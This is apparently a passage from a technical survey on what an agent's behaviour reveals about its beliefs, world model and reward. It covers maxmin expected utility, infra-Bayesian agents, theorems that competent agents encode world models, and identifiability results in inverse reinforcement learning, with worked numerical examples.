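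Now suppose she has to place a limit order, which specifies in advance how much to trade at each price. If every price from −1 to 1 is equally likely and the price carries no information about the asset's value, she does better by buying below zero and selling above it than by again refusing to trade between −0.5 and 0.5. The extra purchases and sales are equal on average, and she buys at lower prices than she sells at, so she gains an extra 0.125 on average whatever the asset turns out to be worth. She therefore chooses an order that a Bayesian could also have chosen. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a similar result for a broad class of ambiguity-averse traders, including some who are also unsure how prices relate to values. For models with a set of distributions, they find a Bayesian explanation whose prior lies in the closed convex hull of that set.

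A policy specifies in advance what to do in every situation that might come up. Suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent chooses between a certain 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if an event happens, or between 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Always taking the certain payment is worth 0.4, while always betting is worth ½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever the event's probability p. An agent that judges whole policies by their worst case will therefore bet in either case, and so will a Bayesian who thinks the event has a probability of one half. To detect the agent's ambiguity aversion, an observer must present the two choices as separate problems and assume that the agent has the same beliefs in both.

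### Recovering the set of distributions

An observer who knows the agent's complete ranking of acts can determine the whole set of distributions. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved this in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986) for acts that assign a lottery over outcomes to each state. They wanted a theory that could explain an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns. The first contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People tend to be indifferent between the colors within each urn but prefer to bet on the first urn.

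Besides standard conditions such as transitivity and continuity, Gilboa and Schmeidler use two special axioms. The first, certainty-independence, is that if the agent prefers act f to act g, it also prefers a mixture of f and a certain outcome to the same mixture of g and that outcome. The second, uncertainty aversion, is that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For an agent with the probability range 0.3 to 0.7, the bets for and against the event are each worth 0.3, but an even mixture of them is worth 0.5.

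Their theorem is that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a utility u and a closed convex set C of distributions such that the agent ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over C. The utility is unique up to scale and an added constant. The set C is unique too, unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

The proof of uniqueness uses another separating boundary. If two closed convex sets differ, one contains a distribution P not in the other. Some act then has a lower expected utility under P than under any distribution in the other set, so its worst-case value differs between the two sets. The agent's choice between this act and a guaranteed outcome of intermediate value shows which set it has. For example, the bet against the event has a worst-case value of 0.3 if the event's probability ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, but 0.4 if it ranges from 0.3 to 0.6. If the agent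 prefers a guaranteed 0.35 to the bet, the observer can exclude the second range.

Like Savage's theorem, this result assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state. But Baccelli argues that the assumption matters less here, because a worst-case agent is sensitive to the scale of utility in each state. In an example of this sensitivity from Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld, decision a loses 0.5 in the first state and 2 in the second, while decision b loses 1 in both. Someone who minimizes the largest possible loss chooses b. In another currency, whose unit is worth 0.5 old units in the first state and 2 in the second, the losses from a become 1 and 1, and those from b become 2 and 0.5. Someone following the same rule then chooses a.

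A Bayesian can compensate for a state-dependent rescaling of utility by adjusting the prior, but a worst-case agent usually can't. Suppose we multiply the utility by k₁ in the first state and k₂ in the second. To keep the products of probability and utility the same, we must replace each distribution (p, 1 − p) in the agent's set with (p/k₁, (1 − p)/k₂), which must still sum to 1. Many values of k₁ and k₂ satisfy this condition for a single p, but only k₁ = k₂ = 1 satisfies it for both p = 0.3 and p = 0.7. Baccelli proves more generally that no rescaling works if the distributions that generate the set include as many linearly independent distributions as there are states.

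The proof assumes that any effect of the state on utility is the same for every act, and the observer can't check this assumption from choices either. Baccelli also warns that a set inferred this way may combine the agent's beliefs with its attitude to uncertainty, as with the agent that gives the best case a weight of 0.3. Still, a range of probabilities can, surprisingly, be easier to identify than a single probability.

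### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a working infra-Bayesian agent for simple decision problems in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Its beliefs combine ordinary probabilities with Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities. The program represents these beliefs as sets and stores only the extreme points of each set, since mixtures of those points never change the worst case. When the set has only one member, the agent's choices and regret exactly match those of a Bayesian agent in all four two-armed bandits they tested.

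In another experiment, the agent chooses between two arms whose chances of paying 1 may change at every step. It knows only that the first arm's chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's is between 0.4 and 0.8. It always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The researchers compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range. Some of these agents preferred the first arm and did worse. But the researchers note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. So would any Bayesian who expects the second arm to pay more often on average and thinks that past payments carry no information about future ones. If we know that the agent wants the payments, its behavior shows only that it considers the second arm at least as good as the first.

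A third experiment has real risks. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has no probability for being in a risky world. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, Aryal and colleagues obtained these results:

| Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
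|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for a risky world | 4% | 9.6 |
| Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for a risky world | 65% | 609.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent clearly does better than a Bayesian who thinks risky worlds are rare. But its results match those of a Bayesian who thinks they are common, so an observer who saw only these results could not tell whether the agent was uncertain about the risk or nearly sure of it. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior.

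The researchers also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already decided what to put in a closed box. The agent can take either the closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that contains 1. The closed box contains 10 if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open box, and is empty otherwise. The agent takes only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55.

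Taking one box rules out some explanations. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both boxes gains an extra 1, so by Wald's theorem no prior over the contents supports taking one box, as long as that prior doesn't depend on what the agent does. The minimax theorem doesn't apply, because the chance that the closed box is full depends on the agent's policy. But taking one box doesn't show that the agent has a set of distributions. The agent knows the payments and the predictor's accuracy, and a Bayesian with the same information who chose among policies would also take one box. So would an agent that follows Jeffrey's theory, because taking only one box is evidence that the closed box is full.

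A better test would use the arm whose chance of paying is between 0.3 and 0.7. In one run, the agent would choose between that arm and a certain payment of 0.4. In a separate run, it would choose between the same payment and a bet that pays 1 when the arm doesn't pay. The infra-Bayesian agent would take the certain payment both times, while a Bayesian with linear utility and the same prior in both runs would take at least one of the bets.

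## What good performance fixes about the agent's world model

An observer who knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its utility can explain the same behavior with different combinations of the two. The observer can learn much more if they know the agent's goals and know that it achieves many of them nearly as often as any policy could. An agent that acted on badly wrong probabilities would fail too often at some of these goals, so the observer can work out roughly how the real environment behaves from the policy alone.

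To estimate one unknown probability, the observer offers the agent a choice between two goals whose odds of success depend on it, then varies the goals step by step until the agent switches from one to the other. At this threshold the two goals are about equally likely to succeed, which gives an equation for the probability.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and whose only goal is to cure the patient. A hidden variable, either 0 or 1, determines which treatment works. An experimenter sets this variable to 1 with probability α and watches the agent's choice as α increases. An optimal agent switches treatments at exactly the α where both are equally likely to cure the patient.

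For example, suppose treatment A cures a fraction x of the patients whose variable is 1 and nobody else, while treatment B cures a fraction y of the others. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.4, then 0.4x = 0.6y, so x is 1.5 times y. If the agent is also indifferent at α = 0.4 between A and an older treatment that cures 24 percent of all patients, then 0.4x = 0.24, so x is 0.6 and y is 0.4. These are the real cure rates and not just the agent's estimates, because an agent with wrong estimates would switch at the wrong point and cure fewer patients.

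### Causal models from adapting to change

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) shows only that some optimal controller chooses its action as a deterministic function of the system's state. People often cite it for the claim that a good controller must contain a model, but the function could be trivial, such as always taking the same action. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a more precise result using thresholds.

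Their agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis. The environment consists of variables that influence one another. A causal model of it has two parts: a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. The observer knows the utility, which depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The decision doesn't affect those variables.

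The agent has to cope with changes to the environment, and it knows which change has occurred. A change may fix a variable at some value, shift it or flip it, or hide one of the agent's observations. It may also be a mixture of changes applied with given probabilities. Richens and Everitt assume that no single policy is best for every possible environment, since otherwise the agent wouldn't need to adapt. They prove that for almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal policies under all such changes determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes.

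The umbrella example shows how mixtures reveal a probability. Suppose we know that the person loses 1 by carrying the umbrella and 2 by getting wet, so she should carry it when the chance of rain is above one half. The usual chance of rain is an unknown p, and she usually leaves the umbrella at home. We then force rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone, which makes the chance of rain q + (1 − q)p. If she is optimal and starts to carry the umbrella at q = 0.375, the chance of rain at that point must be one half, so p is 0.2.

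She doesn't have to be perfect. If her regret can be as high as 0.1, she may make the wrong choice whenever the chance of rain is between 0.45 and 0.55. Switching at 0.375 then shows only that p is between 0.12 and 0.28. With a regret of at most 0.05, the range is half as wide, from 0.16 to 0.24. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. With more regret, the observer may also miss some of the weaker causal arrows.

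An agent's response to changes in its environment also shows which way the causal arrows point. Suppose an agent has to guess whether there is a fire and can see whether there is smoke. Smoke and fire would usually occur together whichever one caused the other. But when someone runs a smoke machine, an agent that does well ignores the smoke. If smoke caused fire, the agent would have to guess that there is a fire to do well.

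The words "almost all" exclude some finely balanced cases. For example, a variable might affect the spread of another but not its average. If only the average matters for expected utility, changing the first variable never changes the best decision, so the policy contains no information about it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse result that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret under all these changes.

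To meet the theorem's strict requirement, a doctor would have to make good decisions from the first day in any ward, regardless of how the patients there had already been treated. The theorem also excludes agents whose actions change the environment, such as robots, although Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it to some sequential problems in 2025.

### Transition probabilities from many goals

An agent might instead stay in one environment and pursue many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study this case under four assumptions:

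- The environment is an MDP without a reward or a discount rate. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent always sees the current state, and its policy picks a single action for each history and goal.
- A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n simple goals has depth n. A composite goal lists several sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them.
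- For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. The number δ is the agent's failure rate.

They assume nothing about the agent's training, its internal design or its rationality. Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Their Theorem 1 is that for n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ with

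|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof uses choices between two goals that differ in their first action. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right from a marked square, and P is its chance of reaching the next square. One goal is to take action a first and then try the move N times, returning to the marked square each time, with at most k successes. The other is to take a different action b first and then make the same N tries, with more than k successes. The robot's first action commits it to one of the goals. It can always get back to the marked square eventually, so the best chance of achieving either goal depends only on P. Each try consists of two simple goals, so N tries plus the first action make a goal of depth 2N + 1.

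With 10 tries and P = 0.3, the best chances are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | b |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | a |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

An optimal robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates P as 3/10. A robot with a different P might also switch there, but only if P is between about 0.26 and 0.36. If the observer knows only that the robot's failure rate is at most 0.5, the range is still no wider than 0.20 to 0.42. A robot that chooses the less likely goal can't succeed more often than that goal allows, so it can stay within that failure rate only if the two goals have fairly similar chances.

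The number of successes in N tries has a mean of NP and a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). Richens and colleagues show that the agent must switch within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing this distance by N gives the general bound on the error in P̂. With 50 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.073.

The error therefore shrinks like 1/√n, even for an agent that usually fails. An agent with δ = 0.9 may be only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best policy, but if it maintains this over 1,000 tries, the error for P = 0.5 is at most 0.05. When δ is small and n is large, the error is even smaller, of order δ/√n + 1/n.

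Rare transitions are harder to estimate. For P = 0.001, 50 tries and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0046, more than four times the probability. An agent can do well at goals of limited depth without knowing much about very rare events.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by letting the agent choose its actions at random and see only part of the state. For agents that randomize, the error is still of order 1/√n, but the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two goals. It would succeed half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, and its choices would reveal nothing about P.

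Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at. A goal such as "at most 25 successes in 50 tries" combines more than 600 trillion sequences, one for each order of successes and failures that meets the goal. Goals that combine only two sequences are enough, and they give an error of order (log n)/n.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the bound of Richens and colleagues has a zero in the denominator and so provides no information. Their Theorem 2 shows that a better proof could not fix this. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", its policy puts no limits on any single transition probability.

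To see why, suppose all actions in an environment have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for every one-step goal, so any policy is optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are. The observer therefore can't rule out any probability from 0 to 1 for the transition from s to s′.

In this report's terms, each transition probability is a free property. The observer learns that the agent's action is at least as likely as any other to lead to the target states, but not how likely any action is to succeed. The observer can learn these probabilities from longer goals, because the agent then has to weigh different numbers of successes with the same action.

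### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible results. The agents learned from random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps and then planned with what they had learned. The researchers trained 10 agents for each amount of experience. The extraction algorithm saw only the agents' choices. These are some of its average errors:

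| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked well for agents with enough experience. For each amount of experience, the researchers found the greatest depth at which the average failure rate was at most 0.04. The average error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth.

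Increasing the goal depth beyond 50 barely reduced the error. Most of the remaining error was probably in the agents' own world models. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action about 100 times in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03. The method seems to have recovered the agents' world models, including these errors.

Richens and colleagues built a model into each agent, so their experiment is a good test of the extraction method but not of the claim that agents trained without an explicit model must contain one.

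### Certifying one transition at a time

A realistic agent is unlikely to be good at every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves a version of this for deterministic agents that are memoryless, meaning they consider only the goal and the current state. If such an agent is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse. The proof has the agent repeat a task. If the agent is 99 percent as likely as the best policy to complete a task once, it is less than half as likely as that policy to complete it 69 times in a row.

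This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth. But it means we can't make the estimates arbitrarily accurate by giving such an agent ever deeper goals, because its failure rate eventually approaches 1.

Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. The agent chooses between exactly k successes in n tries and exactly k + 1. The ratio of the two chances is

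(k + 1)(1 − P) / ((n − k)P),

so an optimal agent prefers k + 1 successes when P is above (k + 1)/(n + 1). Each choice shows whether P is above or below one of these values, which are 1/(n + 1) apart. For a failure rate δ below one half, Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate for a certified transition satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

With n = 50, δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, the first term is 0.011 and the second is 0.014, so the error is at most about 0.025. For example, if the agent prefers 25 successes to both 24 and 26, then P must be between 0.477 and 0.523.

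For the same 50 tries, the earlier bound was 0.073, about three times as large. The experiments of Lu and colleagues make the advantage look a little larger than it is. Their n is the number of tries, while the n in the earlier formula is the number of simple goals, which is about twice as large. The experiments appear to put the same number into both formulas, which makes the earlier bound about 1.4 times too large.

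The new bound is also looser than the earlier one when the number of tries, n, is large, because its second term doesn't shrink as n grows. An agent with a failure rate of 5 percent may aim for the less likely number of successes whenever it is at least 95 percent as likely as the other. For any n, this leaves the odds P/(1 − P) uncertain by about 5 percent in each direction. The chance of "at most k successes", by contrast, becomes more sensitive to P as n grows, so with δ = 0.05 and P = 0.5, the earlier bound is tighter beyond about 1,300 tries.

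To certify a transition, the algorithm of Lu and colleagues asks the agent to make each of these choices, works out which values of P would make every choice acceptable, and checks that the true P is among them. The algorithm therefore needs the true value, or a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. An observer who already has this value learns that the agent's choices reflect it, but learns nothing new about the environment.

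Richens and colleagues' method doesn't use the true value, but the observer still has to know that the agent meets the guarantee. Watching the agent attempt the goals would make the method unnecessary, because each attempt includes many tries of the same transition and the observer could count the successes.

In tests with 20 states and 5 actions, few transitions passed the stricter checks. With δ = 0.01, 26 percent passed at n = 25 and 3.2 percent at n = 400. With δ = 0.15, 53.5 percent passed at n = 25 and 35 percent at n = 400. Certified transitions had much smaller errors than uncertified ones, but this is partly by construction, since the algorithm rejects a transition when the agent's choices don't fit the true probability.

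The results from an Atari-based environment are harder to explain. With δ = 0.01, Lu and colleagues report that the average error rises from 0.028 at n = 10 to 0.053 at n = 100. Their theorem limits the error of certified transitions to less than 0.008 at n = 100, so these averages must include something other than the error of certified transitions.

The researchers ran a more practical test in a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably found the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops.

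### False models that fit the same policy

Without a guarantee of good performance, an observer can easily infer a false model. For example, a robot might always try the left of two doors. The left door opens 40 percent of the time and the right one 90 percent, so the robot is less than half as successful as it could be. But its policy would be optimal if the left door opened 95 percent of the time. An observer who wrongly assumed that the robot was competent might conclude that the left door does open that often.

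Theorem 3.3 of Lu and colleagues is a general version of this example. Suppose the agent's failure rate is above γ for every goal in some set. For any δ smaller than γ, one can construct a false model in which the same policy has a failure rate of at most δ for all these goals. At least one transition probability in this model is wrong by more than

(γ − δ)V / ((2 − δ)n),

where V is the highest possible chance of achieving a goal in the set and n is the maximum depth. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and V = 0.9, this is 0.21 for goals of depth 1, like opening the door. At depth 10 it is only 0.02, because small errors at many steps can add up to a large difference in the chance of success.

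The policy fits the false model as well as a competent agent's policy would fit the true one. The observer can't distinguish the two cases from the agent's choices, so the evidence of competence has to come from somewhere else. This is why Lu and colleagues check each transition against its true probability.

### What kind of invariant this is

Here the rationalization set contains every model of the environment in which the observed policy would meet the guarantee. If the agent does meet the guarantee, the true environment is in the set. All these models must be close to the same estimate P̂, so they must approximately agree with one another.

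A transition probability is therefore a bounded property. In the example with 50 tries, it could be 0.48 in one model and 0.52 in another, but it lies between 0.477 and 0.523 in every model. The fact that it lies in this range is an exact invariant. A stronger guarantee, with a lower failure rate and deeper goals, narrows the range.

Even an optimal agent's choices leave some uncertainty about P at any fixed depth. The general error bound of Richens and colleagues is zero when P is 0, so their method always gives the right estimate for an impossible transition. But an estimate of 0 doesn't show that the transition is impossible, because with 50 tries an optimal agent would make the same choices for any P up to about 0.014.

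The guarantee rules out models in which the agent's choices would be bad, and the remaining models share these invariants. We could infer little about an agent's prior from low regret in every environment of a hypothesis class. Low regret on many goals in one environment is more informative, because only similar environments would make all the same choices nearly optimal.

What the agent is good at determines which properties become invariants. Suppose two variables, such as smoke and fire, change in the same time step. The transition probabilities show how often they occur together, but usually not which causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every composite goal without this causal information, so their guarantee doesn't establish the direction of causation. Richens and Everitt's guarantee does, because their agent must perform well despite changes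 to the variables themselves.

The same method can recover an agent's beliefs about the environment instead of the facts. Richens and colleagues replace the real environment in the guarantee with the agent's own model, so the agent only has to do well according to that model. The algorithm then returns the agent's model, with the same error bound. This version requires much less than Savage's theorem, which starts from a complete ranking of all options. However, it assumes that the agent has a model and pursues the goals it is given, while the original version assumes only that the agent succeeds.

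### In the policy, but perhaps not in the planning

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Levine similarly notes that the causal theorem leaves open whether and how the agent represents the model internally.

An observer could extract the same probabilities from an enormous lookup table that lists a good first action for every goal but does no planning. In the example with 10 tries, the entry would change from b to a at k = 3, and the observer would again estimate P as 0.3. Whoever filled in the table would have needed that information, even though the table itself makes no predictions.

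An agent's model may also be more accurate than its behavior shows. If the agent has an accurate model but plans badly, it may not meet the guarantee, and the method may return the wrong probabilities. Researchers who examined the agent's internal activations might still find the model. Lu and colleagues make no claims about uncertified transitions because a bad choice there could come from a false model or from a mistake in planning.

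The theorems also assume that the observer can query the policy as many times as necessary and get exact answers. For the causal theorem, Levine lists as an open problem how many queries would be enough if each returned only one action sampled from the policy.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the internal state of an agent that has to find out from experience which of several environments it is in. Suppose the agent comes to the same junction in two buildings, and the exit is to the left in the first and to the right in the second. Every good policy passes through the junction, a wrong turn there loses at least 10 units of value, and the agent's regret is at most 1 in each building. The agent can then take the wrong turn at most 10 percent of the time, so it goes left at least 90 percent of the time in the first building and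 at most 10 percent of the time in the second.

Since the agent sees the same junction in both buildings, the difference must come from its memory. Yamin and colleagues show that the distributions of its memory states in the two buildings must be at least 0.8 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Remembering which way to turn would be enough for this, so the memory need not contain a full model of either building. Yamin and colleagues can recover approximate transition probabilities from the memory only if it also contains enough information to predict how well the agent could do at a range of additional one-step goals, and good performance at the original goals doesn't guarantee that.

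## Observing and predicting behavior across environments when the reward is unknown

An observer who knows the planner and the environment usually still finds many rewards that fit the agent's policy. These rewards predict the same behavior in that environment but may predict different behavior in a new one. The observer can rule out some of these rewards by watching the agent in several environments. The observer can also check whether the remaining rewards all make the same prediction about the new environment, in which case it doesn't matter which of them is true. Both methods require a known planner, because an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward, can fit any behavior in any number of environments.

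### Designing experiments

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh consider perfect planners whose reward depends only on the state they reach, and divide the ambiguity about that reward into two kinds. Representational unidentifiability is the ambiguity that no experiment can remove. It covers the scale of the reward, any added constant, and the possibility that the reward is the same in every state. Experimental unidentifiability is the remaining ambiguity, which arises when two rewards fit everything the observer has seen but would lead to different behavior in some other environment.

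Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may get a reward only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that it passes on some of these paths. The observer can find out which by moving the walls and watching what the agent does. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent's behavior in one new maze shows that y is rewarding, and its behavior in another shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

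If the observer can choose any transition probabilities, a few experiments remove nearly all the experimental ambiguity. The observer first finds the agent's favorite state with a knockout tournament. In each match, the agent can stay in one of two states or move to the other, and its choice shows which state it prefers. All the matches in a round fit into one environment, so a tournament among 100 states takes seven experiments. A similar tournament finds the agent's least favorite state in seven more.

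The observer then compares every other state with the best and worst states. In state s, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the worst state has a reward of 0, the best has a reward of 1, and s has a reward of 0.7, the agent gambles when α is below 0.3 and stays when α is above 0.3. Each experiment halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so ten experiments narrow each range to about 0.001. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error the observer will accept.

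Few observers have this much control. In a simulation by Amin and Singh, the observer could only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the others had none. Even the best method that used a single maze had an average worst error of more than 5. Amin and Singh also propose a greedy rule for an observer who must choose from a fixed list of environments. The rule always picks the environment that is sure to exclude the most remaining rewards. They prove that, with somewhat more experiments, it does almost as well as the best possible plan. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also use several tasks to reduce the ambiguity, mainly in order to do well on new tasks.

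### Two environments can be enough

A noisy agent reveals more in each environment, so the observer may need only two. For the entropy planner, if the reward depends only on the state and the action, all the rewards that fit one policy differ by potential shaping. Now suppose the observer also sees the policy of a second agent, which has the same reward but a different discount rate or different transition probabilities. If two rewards fit both policies, the difference between them must be potential shaping in both environments at once. In other words, there must be functions w and w̃ such that, for every state s and action a,

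w(s) − γE[w(S′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S′)],

where the tilde marks the second environment. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch call the two environments value-distinguishing if this equation can hold only when w or w̃ is constant. The two rewards then differ only by a constant. Their Theorem 2 is that the two policies determine the reward up to an added constant under these conditions:

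- the agents have the same states, actions and reward, and the reward depends only on the state and the action;
- both agents maximize reward plus an entropy bonus of known size;
- the observer knows both policies, both discount rates and all the transition probabilities exactly;
- the two environments are value-distinguishing.

The robot that can charge or work meets the last condition if we observe it at discount rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Let Φ be the potential at 0.9 and Ψ the potential at 0.5. Working on a low battery leaves it low, so the two kinds of shaping agree there only if −0.1Φ(low) = −0.5Ψ(low). Charging a full battery gives the same equation for the full state, so Φ must be five times Ψ in both states. For charging a low battery, we then need

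4.5Ψ(full) − 5Ψ(low) = 0.5Ψ(full) − Ψ(low),

which holds only if Ψ(full) = Ψ(low). The potential is therefore constant. From one discount rate, the observer couldn't tell which battery state was better for the robot to start in. From two, the observer can.

We saw that an observer who is slightly wrong about the discount rate may infer a completely wrong reward. This sensitivity is useful here, because a reward that fits at one rate will usually not fit at another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust, cites a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that agents with different planning horizons can reveal both their discount rates and their rewards.

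Whether two environments are value-distinguishing is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found an equivalent test that a computer can run. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments. Placing I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side and stacking the results for all the actions gives a matrix that has rank 2|S| − 1 if and only if the reward is determined up to a constant. If only the discount rate differs, the test needs only the differences between the first action's transition matrix and each other action's. Stacked, these differences must have rank |S| − 1. The observer therefore learns most when different actions lead to very different places.

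Some rewards can't be identified from behavior, however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't influence. Adding 5 to the reward for every rainy day changes nothing the agent does, so its behavior can't show whether it is rewarded for rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every exogenous variable, meaning one whose next value depends only on its current value. The problem remains even if the probabilities of the weather differ between environments. It doesn't affect predictions of the agent's behavior unless the agent gains some control over the weather.

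In 100 random trials with 18 states and 5 actions, the matrix always had the required rank of 35. But in a 400-state model of a company's investment, its rank was only 552 instead of the required 799, because the company's productivity is exogenous. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. With this assumption, the two policies determine the reward exactly, including the constant.

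The test needs accurate transition probabilities, because a tiny error can change the rank of a matrix. If the estimated transition matrices may be wrong by up to ε, Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value of the stacked matrix to be greater than ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount rate. With four actions, a larger discount rate of 0.9 and an ε of 0.01, that singular value must be above about 0.025.

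### How a reward that fits can fail in a new environment

Often the observer can't set up a second environment but still has to predict what the agent will do in one. An example with γ = 0.9 shows how such a prediction can go wrong. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state x, and action b gives a reward of 2 and leads to state y. Both states lead to the end of the run with no further reward.

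We can shape this reward with a potential of 10 for x and zero for every other state. Action a now gives a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, but the agent loses 10 on the next step, when it leaves x. The return from a is still 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. Action b therefore has the higher return under both rewards, and we cannot distinguish them from any policy in this environment.

Suppose the environment changes and action a leads to y instead. The agent now never visits x, so it never loses the 10:

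| Reward | Return from b | Return from a in training | Return from a after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped | 2 | 1 | 10 |

An observer with the shaped reward would wrongly predict that the agent switches to a.

This is consistent with the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping preserves optimal policies in every environment, because the added reward in their theorem depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. The observer here recorded 10 as the reward for action a, although 9 of it came from reaching x. Recalculating the added reward for the new transition gives a total reward of 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, which makes the prediction correct. As Rawat and Rust explain, rewards that are equivalent under the old transition probabilities can lead to different predictions of behavior under new ones.

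Fu, Luo and Levine's 2018 method learns the reward and the potential as separate functions, so engineers can discard the potential before using the reward in another environment. In a test with simulated four-legged robots that had lost the use of two legs, a robot trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained on the separated reward learned to crawl. According to Rawat and Rust, the method's guarantee holds only if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state.

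### Rewards that depend on the next state

Giving each next state its own reward solves the shaping problem, but it leaves the observer with no evidence about some of the rewards. In the example, action a never led to y during training, so the reward for that transition could be 1 or 1,000 as far as the observer can tell.

The problem also arises when every transition was possible in training. In the delivery truck example, suppose the true reward is 4 for a dry road and 0 for a flooded one, and each is equally likely. Rewards of −488 for a dry road and 492 for a flooded one have the same average of 2, so they fit the driver's behavior equally well. If the chance of a flood rises to 60 percent, the true average falls to 1.6, but the average of the other rewards rises to 100.

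Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalizes this example. Let R₁ be the true reward, τ₁ the old transition probabilities, τ₂ the new ones, and L any function of the state and the action. Then there is a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁ and satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂,

for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed. The observer can't distinguish R₂ from R₁ by anything computed from the old environment's Q-function, including its policies. The average reward of every changed action is therefore a free property.

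To see why, take one state and one action. The numbers R₂(s, a, s′) must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. Two different lists of probabilities both sum to 1, so they can't be multiples of each other. The two equations are therefore independent and always have a solution.

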